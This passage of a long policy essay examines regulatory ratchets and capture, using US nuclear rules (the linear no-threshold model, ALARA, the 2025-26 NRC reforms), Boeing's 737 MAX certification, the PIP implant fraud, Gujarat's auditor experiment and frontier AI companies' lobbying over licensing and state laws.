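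A separate regulation, already law, sets binding time limits on each stage of certification from February 2027. They add up to 260 days, less than half the time companies report now, although notified bodies may pause the clock a limited number of times. The regulation gives these bodies no extra staff, and if they rush to meet the limits, Europe may see the same problems that Carpenter and his colleagues found at the FDA. From 2028 each body will have to publish how long its assessments take and what they cost, so estimates of the delays will no longer depend on industry surveys.

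## Rules that outgrow their purpose: nuclear power

The European Commission proposed loosening the EU's medical device rules less than five years after they took effect. Governments rarely revisit a rule so quickly. Critics of regulation say that governments tighten rules after accidents and don't loosen them later, a pattern they call the regulatory ratchet. Their favourite example is nuclear power. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen compared the industry's regulators to a ratchet wrench, which moves back and forth but only ever tightens the bolt.

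### Why rules accumulate

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government took on new powers in wars and depressions and gave up only some of them afterwards. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan described a similar pattern in safety rules in *Going by the Book* (1982). After a fire or a poisoning, legislators want to show that they have acted, and a new rule is easy to point to. A year without accidents gives them no reason to repeal it, because nobody can tell whether the rule prevented accidents or was never needed.

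Officials also have little to gain from dropping a rule. Like a drug regulator who approves a harmful medicine, an official who signs a repeal will take the blame if an accident follows, but few people will thank her for cheaper electricity. In his executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), President Trump also argued that because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bills applicants by the hour, longer reviews bring in more fees. Those fees don't enlarge the agency's budget, though, because Congress sets it, and the agency doesn't benefit when a reactor opens either.

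Firms that have paid to comply with a rule may stop objecting to it, as Viscusi observed of the textile companies that had met the cotton-dust limit. The rule then loses its best-informed critics, and the firms that would gain most from repeal may not exist yet.

Agencies also judge each rule on its own, and nobody judges their combined burden. Suppose 50 rules each take up one hour of a site manager's week, and each is worth more than an hour of her pay. Each rule is justified on its own, but together they fill more than a working week, and she never has time to walk around the site.

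In *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations*, Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto tried to measure this effect using data on 22 American industries from 1977 to 2012. They estimated that the build-up of federal rules had slowed growth by 0.8 percentage points a year, and that the economy would have been about 25% larger in 2012 if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level. They used the same rough measure of regulation as Goldschlag and Tabarrok, a count of restrictive words. A small error in a growth rate also compounds over 32 years, so the 25% is very uncertain, but the site manager's problem is real either way.

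### The linear no-threshold model

Americans measure radiation doses in rem. The average person receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources such as radon gas and cosmic rays. The NRC limits nuclear workers to 5 rem a year on the job, and generally limits the dose a plant may give a member of the public to 0.1 rem a year.

These limits rest on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. American regulators estimate 0.00058 cancer deaths per person-rem, which is one rem received by one person. The model therefore predicts about six extra deaths whether 10,000 people each receive 1 rem or a million people each receive a hundredth of a rem.

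Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan, among whom cancer rises in proportion to dose at doses above about 10 rem. Below that, any effect is too small to detect. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, so among 10,000 people about 2,000 would die of them anyway. Chance could easily move that number by 80 in either direction, so six extra deaths would be undetectable.

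Critics think the model greatly exaggerates the danger of small doses. Devanney, in *Trump's NRC Executive Order*, calls it "biological nonsense" because it ignores the body's ability to repair damaged DNA. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon the model, partly on the ground that low doses are good for people. The agency rejected them in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for this.

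Trump then ordered the agency to reconsider. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded in July 2026 with *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, which accepted that the body's repair mechanisms complicate the model but found no alternative that scientists agree on and regulators could use. It also cited a 2020 analysis that concluded that a safe threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem, far below the limit for workers. The agency was under presidential pressure to drop the model, so its failure to find a replacement is good evidence that none is ready.

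### Where ALARA should stop

If every dose carries some risk, staying under the limit isn't enough. American rules therefore also require companies to keep exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable", or ALARA. The idea comes from a 1959 recommendation by an international body of radiation experts that doses be "as low as practicable". The experts later changed the wording to emphasise that the effort should be reasonable.

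Regulators can judge whether a precaution is reasonable by putting a dollar value on the radiation exposure it prevents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy* (2022) multiplies $9 million, an estimate of what society would pay to prevent one death, by 0.00058 to get $5,200 per person-rem. A precaution that costs more than that per person-rem prevented is not worth taking.

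Suppose 50 workers near a pipe each receive 0.4 rem a year, or 20 person-rem in all. Each layer of shielding costs $20,000 a year and halves the remaining dose. The first layer prevents 10 person-rem, worth $52,000, and the second prevents five, worth $26,000, so the plant should install both. A third would prevent only 2.5, worth $13,000, so the plant should stop at two, with each worker receiving 0.1 rem.

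In its 2026 proposal, the NRC wrote that plants had often applied these standards "without a reasonable stopping point", and that the amounts they were willing to spend per person-rem varied widely but generally far exceeded its own figure. If the plant in the example used $20,000 per person-rem instead of $5,200, it would install four layers instead of two and spend at a rate of about $34 million for each death prevented.

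The regulation did not require this, since the NRC had said in 2021 that it judged companies on whether they took reasonable measures, not on whether they had reached the lowest possible dose. But an inspector decides what is reasonable, and a cautious manager may buy another layer to avoid an argument. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the industry's main complaint about ALARA has been that "reasonable" is subjective. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Will Politics Put More People's Health at Risk from Radiation Exposure?* describes the opposite danger, that companies often get to interpret the term themselves. Firms also have their own reasons to cut doses, since the industry's safety institute compares plants' doses.

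Workers have benefited from ALARA. In 1980 the workforce at an average American reactor received nearly 800 person-rem, and in recent years it has received well under 100 a year. By the linear model, an annual cut of 700 person-rem prevents about 0.4 cancer deaths per reactor each year, a benefit worth $3.6 million. ALARA accounts for only part of the drop, because plants also break down less often and so need fewer repairs in radioactive areas.

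The price shows how long a rule can go without attention. When the NRC first set one in 1975, published estimates ranged from $10 to $980 per person-rem, and it chose $1,000 as an interim measure. *Use of benefit-cost analysis in establishing Federal radiation protection standards*, an older review, found that neither the NRC nor the Environmental Protection Agency had put much effort into valuing the benefits of its limits. The NRC raised the figure for its general analyses to $2,000 in 1995 and $5,200 in 2022, but the regulation on routine releases from reactors still used the interim $1,000 in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules. Inflation has raised prices about sixfold since 1975, so neglect has made this part of the rule looser.

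### Why American reactors became so expensive

Between 1954 and 1978 the US government authorised 133 civilian reactors that companies went on to complete. Only two of the reactors it has authorised since have entered commercial operation. Both are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and they cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. In his order, Trump blamed the NRC's aversion to risk.

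Other factors were hurting nuclear power before regulation had tightened very far. American demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until 1973 and then slowed sharply. Utilities were cancelling reactors well before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and high interest rates added heavily to the cost of any project that took a decade to build.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, compares the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs fell during the early demonstration projects, rose steeply from the late 1960s, and rose further for plants completed after Three Mile Island. Costs rose much more slowly in France and several other countries, and fell by about half in South Korea between its first reactors and those of the 2000s. So nothing in the technology itself makes reactors more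 expensive over time.

Jonathan Koomey and two colleagues replied in 2017 that the study relied on "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. At 8% a year, interest adds about 22% to the cost of a plant if spending is spread evenly over five years, and about 51% if it is spread over ten. Overnight figures omit one of the main ways a slow regulator, or a badly run project, raises costs. Koomey's group also doubted the Korean figures, which came from the industry and had not been independently checked.

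The Korean comparison does not show that looser rules made reactors cheaper, because one state-controlled utility repeatedly built similar designs there, while dozens of American utilities ordered plants that differed from one another. ALARA can't be the whole explanation, because regulators around the world have adopted it, including those in countries where costs rose slowly. If it did more damage in the United States, the reason must be how Americans applied it.

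*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, is the best attempt to separate the causes of rising costs in the United States. When companies built the same design more than once, the later plants cost more than the first. More than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" items such as engineering and the supervision of workers, rather than from the reactor hardware. The containment building, the thick shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017. Safety rules explained roughly 30% of that increase, and most of the rest came from falling productivity on site and other design changes. At recent American plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

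Safety rules may also be responsible for some of the soft costs. A new rule can require more inspectors and paperwork, and leave crews idle while engineers revise designs. Cohen reported that new requirements in the 1970s increased the steel in a plant of a given size by 41% and the piping by 50%, and he blamed constant changes during construction for much of the delay. The 30% therefore probably underestimates what regulation added. Even so, when a contractor's productivity falls so far short of expectations, some of the causes are not regulatory.

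### The case for the tighter rules

Some of the rules adopted after accidents were plainly worth having. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around the cables. The fire disabled much of the reactor's emergency cooling because cables for the main and backup systems ran close together, and engineers had not anticipated that one fire could destroy both. The NRC later required plants to separate these cables.

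Regulators also had a good reason to tighten rules as the industry grew. If ten reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, the country can expect one accident every thousand years. With a hundred reactors, it can expect one every century unless each reactor becomes ten times safer. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), Charles Komanoff found that the real cost of building American nuclear plants more than doubled between 1971 and 1978, and he attributed this largely to efforts to stop the total risk from growing with the number of plants. The cost of coal plants also rose by about two-thirds, partly because of new pollution controls.

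Nobody has shown that radiation from an American commercial reactor killed a member of the public. At Three Mile Island, about two million people nearby received an average of about 0.001 rem, from which the linear model predicts roughly one death. This record can't settle whether the rules are too strict, because a country with exactly the right rules and a country with twice as many as it needed could both have it. Defenders of the rules still credit them for the record, while critics say it proves that reactors are safe enough already. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 showed how much harm a failure can do. It forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, and a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the plant's operator had captured the Japanese regulators.

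The presidential commission on Three Mile Island gave the critics some support. It blamed poor training and poor attitudes at the company and the NRC more than faulty equipment. It also warned that the existing rules were so voluminous and complex that they could make plants less safe, because people concentrated on complying with them. The NRC still added many more requirements after the accident.

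Keeping reactors closed also harms people, though the victims are hard to identify. The Tennessee Valley Authority shut its reactors in 1985 over safety concerns, and Edson Severnini (2017) found that its coal plants made up almost all of the lost electricity. Pollution rose around those plants, and babies born nearby weighed less. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for each unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution. Trump's order makes the same point about substitutes, which is its strongest argument. A rule that slightly reduces the risk from reactors can increase deaths if it leads utilities to burn coal instead.

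### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Trump told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and publish final versions within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. He also gave it at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor of any type, and told it to enforce that limit by capping the fees it could charge. He told the agency to weigh the benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Companies may use test data from Energy and War Department reactors | Final, October 2026 |
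| Faster hearings when opponents contest a licence | Final, October 2026 |
| Safety advisory committee reviews only novel or important issues | Direct final rule, announced November 2026 |
| Overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight | Proposed, July and September 2026 |
| End of ALARA | Proposed, July 2026 |

The change on test data is the easiest to defend because it removes duplicated work without changing the standard. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that an applicant must still meet every NRC requirement and identify any differences between the demonstration and commercial reactors that could affect safety.

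The narrower role for the advisory committee carries more risk. Its independent experts have reviewed reactor designs for the NRC since the 1950s. Under the new rule they will focus on "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This is a sensible use of their time if officials can recognise a new danger in a familiar design. The cables that burned at Browns Ferry had not seemed novel or noteworthy before the fire. The 18-month limit could also make reviewers hurry, as the FDA's deadlines seem to have done.

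Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes the July licensing proposal as 553 pages long and possibly the most consequential in a generation. The proposal to drop ALARA drew more public attention. The NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which companies must take specified precautions as doses pass certain levels below the limit. The agency rejected explaining more clearly that ALARA requires only reasonable measures, because it doubted this would change habits built up over decades.

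Under the NRC's proposed rule, companies could apply case by case for higher limits on public exposure, and workers could exceed some annual limits if their doses over several years stayed low enough. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that the agency would also raise the dose limits for radioactive releases. However, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" and that the standards for exposure would not change, according to McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026).

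Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people living near nuclear sites could receive higher doses than they do now. The NRC expects the remaining rules and the industry's own habits to keep doses low. It also expects the change to save companies, states and itself about $10.5 million a year. At the agency's value of $5,200 per person-rem, an extra 2,000 person-rem a year would roughly cancel that saving. That dose, equal to an extra 0.02 rem for each of 100,000 workers, would cause about one more cancer death a year under the linear model.

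Both the saving and the likely harm are therefore small for an industry with more than 90 reactors. The saving would be only about $100,000 per reactor even if hospitals and universities, which must follow the same rules, got none of it. The NRC could not quantify every benefit, and Nieh expects the main gains to go to companies designing new, smaller reactors, because clearer requirements would help them plan. Even so, ending ALARA would probably not lower the price of a plant like Vogtle by much.

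Some people who want reform have criticized the order. Devanney finds most of it too vague to mean anything, and the NRC's decision to keep the linear model will not have satisfied him. Greenwald (2026), of the pro-nuclear Nuclear Innovation Alliance, wrote before the proposal appeared that changes should follow the best science through a process that keeps the public's trust. The industry has an interest in this, because an accident soon after the reforms could lead to stricter rules than the old ones.

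### How to take a rule away

Since the 1980s, the NRC's "backfit" rule has generally required the agency to show that a new requirement for an existing plant would improve safety substantially and by enough to justify the cost. The rule slows the accumulation of requirements but doesn't reverse it, because it applies to each new requirement separately and doesn't remove existing ones.

Expiry dates would remove old rules automatically, and in a separate order of April 2025 Trump told the NRC and other energy agencies to add them to many of their regulations. They suit reporting forms better than the rules for a reactor, which may run for 60 years. A company that can't tell which rules will still exist when its plant opens faces the same uncertainty Cohen blamed for the costs of the 1970s. A rule on separating cables could also lapse because officials were too busy to renew it.

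Retrospective review, in which an agency checks whether a rule has worked as expected, is slower but keeps useful rules in force. American presidents have asked for such reviews since the 1970s, and the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires them within ten years for rules that heavily burden small firms. The usual weakness is that the agency reviews its own work and has to take staff away from writing new rules to do it. The NRC kept its practices under ALARA until a president ordered a change, which fits Yandle's view that settled rules usually change only after an outside shock.

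Reviewers also need data from before and after a change. Rogers could judge the lighter rules for medical devices because the FDA had recorded injuries for decades. The NRC could do the same, since it has recorded workers' radiation doses for just as long and could see within a few years whether they rise without ALARA. But the proposal would cut back some of the dose reports that companies must file. If the agency kept full reporting for the first ten years, it would know whether to restore some of the old requirement.

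## Can inspectors be kept independent of the firms they inspect?

The NRC relies on employers to measure their workers' radiation doses. Most regulators of complex technologies depend on industry in similar ways, since the people who best understand an airliner or a reactor usually work for the company that designed it.

This dependence gives a firm several ways to influence its own inspection. Its employees may carry out checks on the regulator's behalf, or it may choose and pay the auditor. An official may hope to work for the firm one day. The regulator may see only the test results that the firm decides to send. If a firm uses any of these to escape scrutiny, the result is corrosive capture.

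### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

For more than 50 years, the FAA has let manufacturers' employees make some certification decisions, and in 2005 it expanded the work a company could take on. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

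The Boeing employees who do this work, called authorised representatives, stay on the company's payroll. The FAA meant to delegate routine work and review new or safety-critical designs itself. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, World of Aviation reports.

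### The software on the 737 MAX

The MAX was an update of an airliner the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

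Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training, and Southwest had ordered 200. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim, because presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classed MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have led the FAA to examine it more closely.

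Boeing already had evidence that the software could be dangerous. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result.

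In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it could move the tail much further at low speed. Hours later, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. One authorised representative had asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could trigger the software. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised the problem again, but colleagues dismissed the concern and the FAA never heard about it.

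### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS, which the pilots' manual did not mention, pushed the nose down more than 20 times as they struggled to raise it. The aircraft crashed into the sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had appeared on the aircraft's previous flight. A third pilot in the cockpit on that flight realised that cutting electrical power to the tail controls would stop the dive, but the crew did not record what they had done.

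The FAA told airlines how to respond to the fault but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December 2018 the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

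### What the investigators found

After an 18-month inquiry, the House Transportation Committee blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and described the FAA's weak oversight as the result of regulatory capture. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who replied said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers also overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

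Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But staff working for the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee were also critical, concluding that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests that the FAA ran while deciding whether the MAX could fly again. In a January 2021 deal to avoid prosecution, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022.

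Capture explains only part of this. Managers who side with a company against their own engineers fit the definition fairly well if the company pressed them to do so, but officials whom a company has deceived don't, because they may have been trying to protect the public. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Stricter enforcement of that process would therefore probably not have prevented the crashes.

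### How much the FAA delegates now

Congress changed the process in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. A manufacturer must now tell the FAA about any system that can control the aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on a critical system. It also approves each representative a company picks and can fine managers who interfere with a representative's work.

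The FAA still delegates a great deal, but it now does more of the design review itself. The FAA (2026) reported that it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors before approving the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, in August 2026. The review took almost a decade, partly because Boeing had to redesign a system that keeps ice off the engines. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the FAA's approval of the larger MAX 10 in October triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet.

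Each new aircraft needs a certificate confirming that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) began letting Boeing issue some of them again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. Their findings were similar, so the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing all of them from 20 July 2026. The similar findings are encouraging, though Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors.

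The FAA's own final checks were not reliable either, despite its independence. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted the bolts that held it. The FAA had issued that aircraft's certificate itself, but the cabin lining hid the panel by the time the aircraft was finished. The agency then limited Boeing to 38 MAX jets a month, and by the summer of 2026 it had raised the limit to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The FAA argues that returning the final check to Boeing frees FAA inspectors to look for faults earlier in production, when they could have noticed that the bolts were missing.

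### The breast implants that passed inspection

An outside auditor, like a firm's own staff, may have a reason to please the firm, because a firm that chooses and pays its auditor can switch to another. Even an auditor that isn't trying to please the firm can miss a great deal.

Under the EU's old device rules, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), the company that made the industrial-silicone implants, hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to approve its quality controls. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland didn't test the implants or examine the purchasing records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. The fraud was discovered only after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then,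 some 300,000 women around the world had received the implants.

Nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland knew about the fraud. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the old rules did not generally require certifiers to make surprise visits or test devices unless they had evidence of a problem. The new EU device law requires a surprise visit at least once every five years.

### The Gujarat experiment

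The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 its most polluting factories have had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report, and no audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants could choose auditors known to be lenient, and many audits cost less than taking the measurements would have.

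Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to some plants in both groups to repeat the auditors' measurements.

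| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant decides | Random assignment |
| Average fee per plant, per year | About 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from a central fund |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors expected | A random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |
| Readings that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 6% |

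Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution followed a bell curve, a drop that large would make a plant in the middle of the range cleaner than about 58% of plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, presumably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had rarely punished anyone.

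Duflo and her colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business. The experiment was also short, and plants might have found new ways to bribe their auditors if it had run longer. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

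### Officials who later join the industry

An inspector on a government salary may still favour firms that could later hire her. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad reported that 15 of 55 doctors who had reviewed cancer drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010 went on to work or consult for drug companies. This shows an opportunity for favouritism, but not that it happened.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found stronger evidence at the US patent office by comparing examiners' decisions with their later careers. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other potential employers. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The extra patents claimed more but had less influence on later inventions, as measured by citations.

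The leniency could be innocent, because an examiner may admire a firm's work, approve its applications for that reason and later want to join it. Chicago Booth notes that these data alone can't show whether examiners approved applications in the hope of a job. But admiration doesn't easily explain why examiners were more lenient when firms were hiring, or why the resulting patents were worse.

The revolving door does not always produce leniency. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, tended to win tougher penalties if they later joined firms that defended companies against the agency. Those firms want lawyers who have shown that they can win. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025) concludes that the revolving door's effect varies between agencies.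 The risk of leniency is probably greatest where an official makes many small decisions that nobody else checks.

### Why regulators delegate anyway

Regulators delegate because manufacturers have expertise that agencies struggle to hire. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines flew more than ten million flights a year and lost one passenger in an accident. This is strong evidence that flying can be very safe under delegation, but weaker evidence for the expanded delegation of the last two decades, because many of the aircraft in service were approved before it began. Boeing developed the 787 and the MAX under the expanded system, and both were grounded over safety problems.

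In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the certification work itself. That is only about $2.20 per domestic passenger that year. Finding 10,000 people who understand modern aircraft would be harder, since most of them already work for the manufacturers. Their knowledge would also start to go out of date once they joined the government.

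Boeing's own employees spotted the danger in MCAS. An independent inspector might not have thought to ask about its reliance on a single sensor. Oversight failed because colleagues could overrule the employees who raised the problem, and nobody was required to tell the FAA about it.

### Safeguards and their costs

The least burdensome safeguard is to ensure that warnings reach the regulator. Company employees who act for the regulator should have to report unresolved safety concerns to it directly, and managers should have no say in what they report. This would waste some time on false alarms. Firms could also be required to register important safety tests before running them and submit every result, as American law has required for most drug trials since 2007. Under such a rule, the FAA would have learned that a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS.

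Regulators should do the review themselves where a mistake could kill many people or the technology is new, and delegate the rest. This takes expert staff, and it can delay useful products while the staff catch up. To stop firms from presenting a new system as a familiar one, the regulator also needs to see the whole design before choosing what to review.

If outside auditors do the checking, the regulator should assign them, pay them from a common fund and repeat some of their audits without warning. In Gujarat the average fee rose by 21,000 rupees per plant, or roughly $420. If repeating an audit cost as much as the original, repeating a fifth of them would add 9,000 rupees per plant, bringing the total to a little over twice the old price. That is still cheap, especially since many of the old audits produced little useful information. A levy on the regulated firms could pay for it, though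 a flat levy would weigh more heavily on small firms.

Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but a new technology may have only a few. Proposals for AI auditors face the same problem. The PIP case supports surprise visits and tests of products bought from ordinary suppliers. Both cost more than reading a company's paperwork, but the company can't prepare for them.

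The evidence is weakest for long bans on officials joining the industry. A ban might have prevented some bad patents, but it would also discourage people from joining the agency, particularly if it paid less than the industry. Having a second official review a random sample of decisions would deter favouritism without shrinking the pool of recruits, though it would take up the reviewers' time.

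## What AI companies and their critics have asked for

Some of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have been asking governments for rules since 2023. Some critics say the companies want strict rules that would keep out rivals, while others say they want rules too weak to restrain anyone.

### Licences, and second thoughts

In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits, and said new laws should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source projects. An IBM executive at the same hearing opposed a new agency and preferred to regulate particular uses of AI.

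Critics soon accused Altman of trying to shut out competitors. In an essay that June, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen borrowed Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists and warned of "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". In October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. Both critics had something to lose from licensing. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and a licensing agency might have stopped Meta's releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

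OpenAI was less enthusiastic about rules that were close to becoming law. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that it had lobbied EU officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk under the AI Act. When a senator asked Altman in May 2025 about a European-style system of prior approval, he said it would be "disastrous". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a dramatic political shift over the same period, with the federal government now worried about overregulation.

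Neither fear of AI nor a wish to keep out rivals easily explains OpenAI's reversal on licensing. AI models were more capable in 2025 than in 2023, so anyone who feared them had more reason to want licences, and licences would still have made it harder for rivals to compete. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI adjusted to a new government.

### The state laws on transparency

California nearly passed a stricter law in 2024. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm, and the state could have sued those that didn't. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but he vetoed it.

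Newsom signed SB 53, which focused on disclosure, a year later. Anthropic had endorsed the bill three weeks before he signed it. OpenAI had urged him to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying with California's too, and technology trade groups opposed the bill. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, after negotiations had made it more like the Californian law, and both OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. Amodei writes that Anthropic also helped pass a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, in early 2026.

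These endorsements are weak evidence of anyone's motives because the laws required little new from the leading companies, which already published safety procedures and test results.

The industry put more effort into preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for up to ten years. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

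### The charge of capture, and the campaign funds

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies from the California law.

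Sacks was right that Anthropic had backed the state laws. But Anthropic had little influence on most of the legislators who passed them. The laws' main opponents were other large AI companies and their investors, which suggests that most incumbents did not expect the laws to protect them.

Opponents of regulation have also had more money. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, supports candidates who want light national rules instead of state ones. Its early backers included Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the data company Palantir. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs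 candidates who favour AI safety rules.

### June 2026: two companies' plans and a House draft

On 4 June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill on frontier AI. It would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years and included a voluntary federal testing programme, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an AI safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

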